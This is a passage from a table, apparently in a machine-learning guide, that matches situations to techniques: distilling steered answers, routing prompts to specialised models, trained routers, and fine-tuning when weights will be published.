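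| A steered system that works well, with a settled goal and growing traffic | Training on checked steered answers |
| Several specialised models and prompts that each belong to one field | Sending each prompt to the best model for that field |
| Several specialised models and prompts that mix fields | A trained router, if it beats the best single model in a test |
| Weights that the developer will publish | Fine-tuning, because the steering does not come with the weights |
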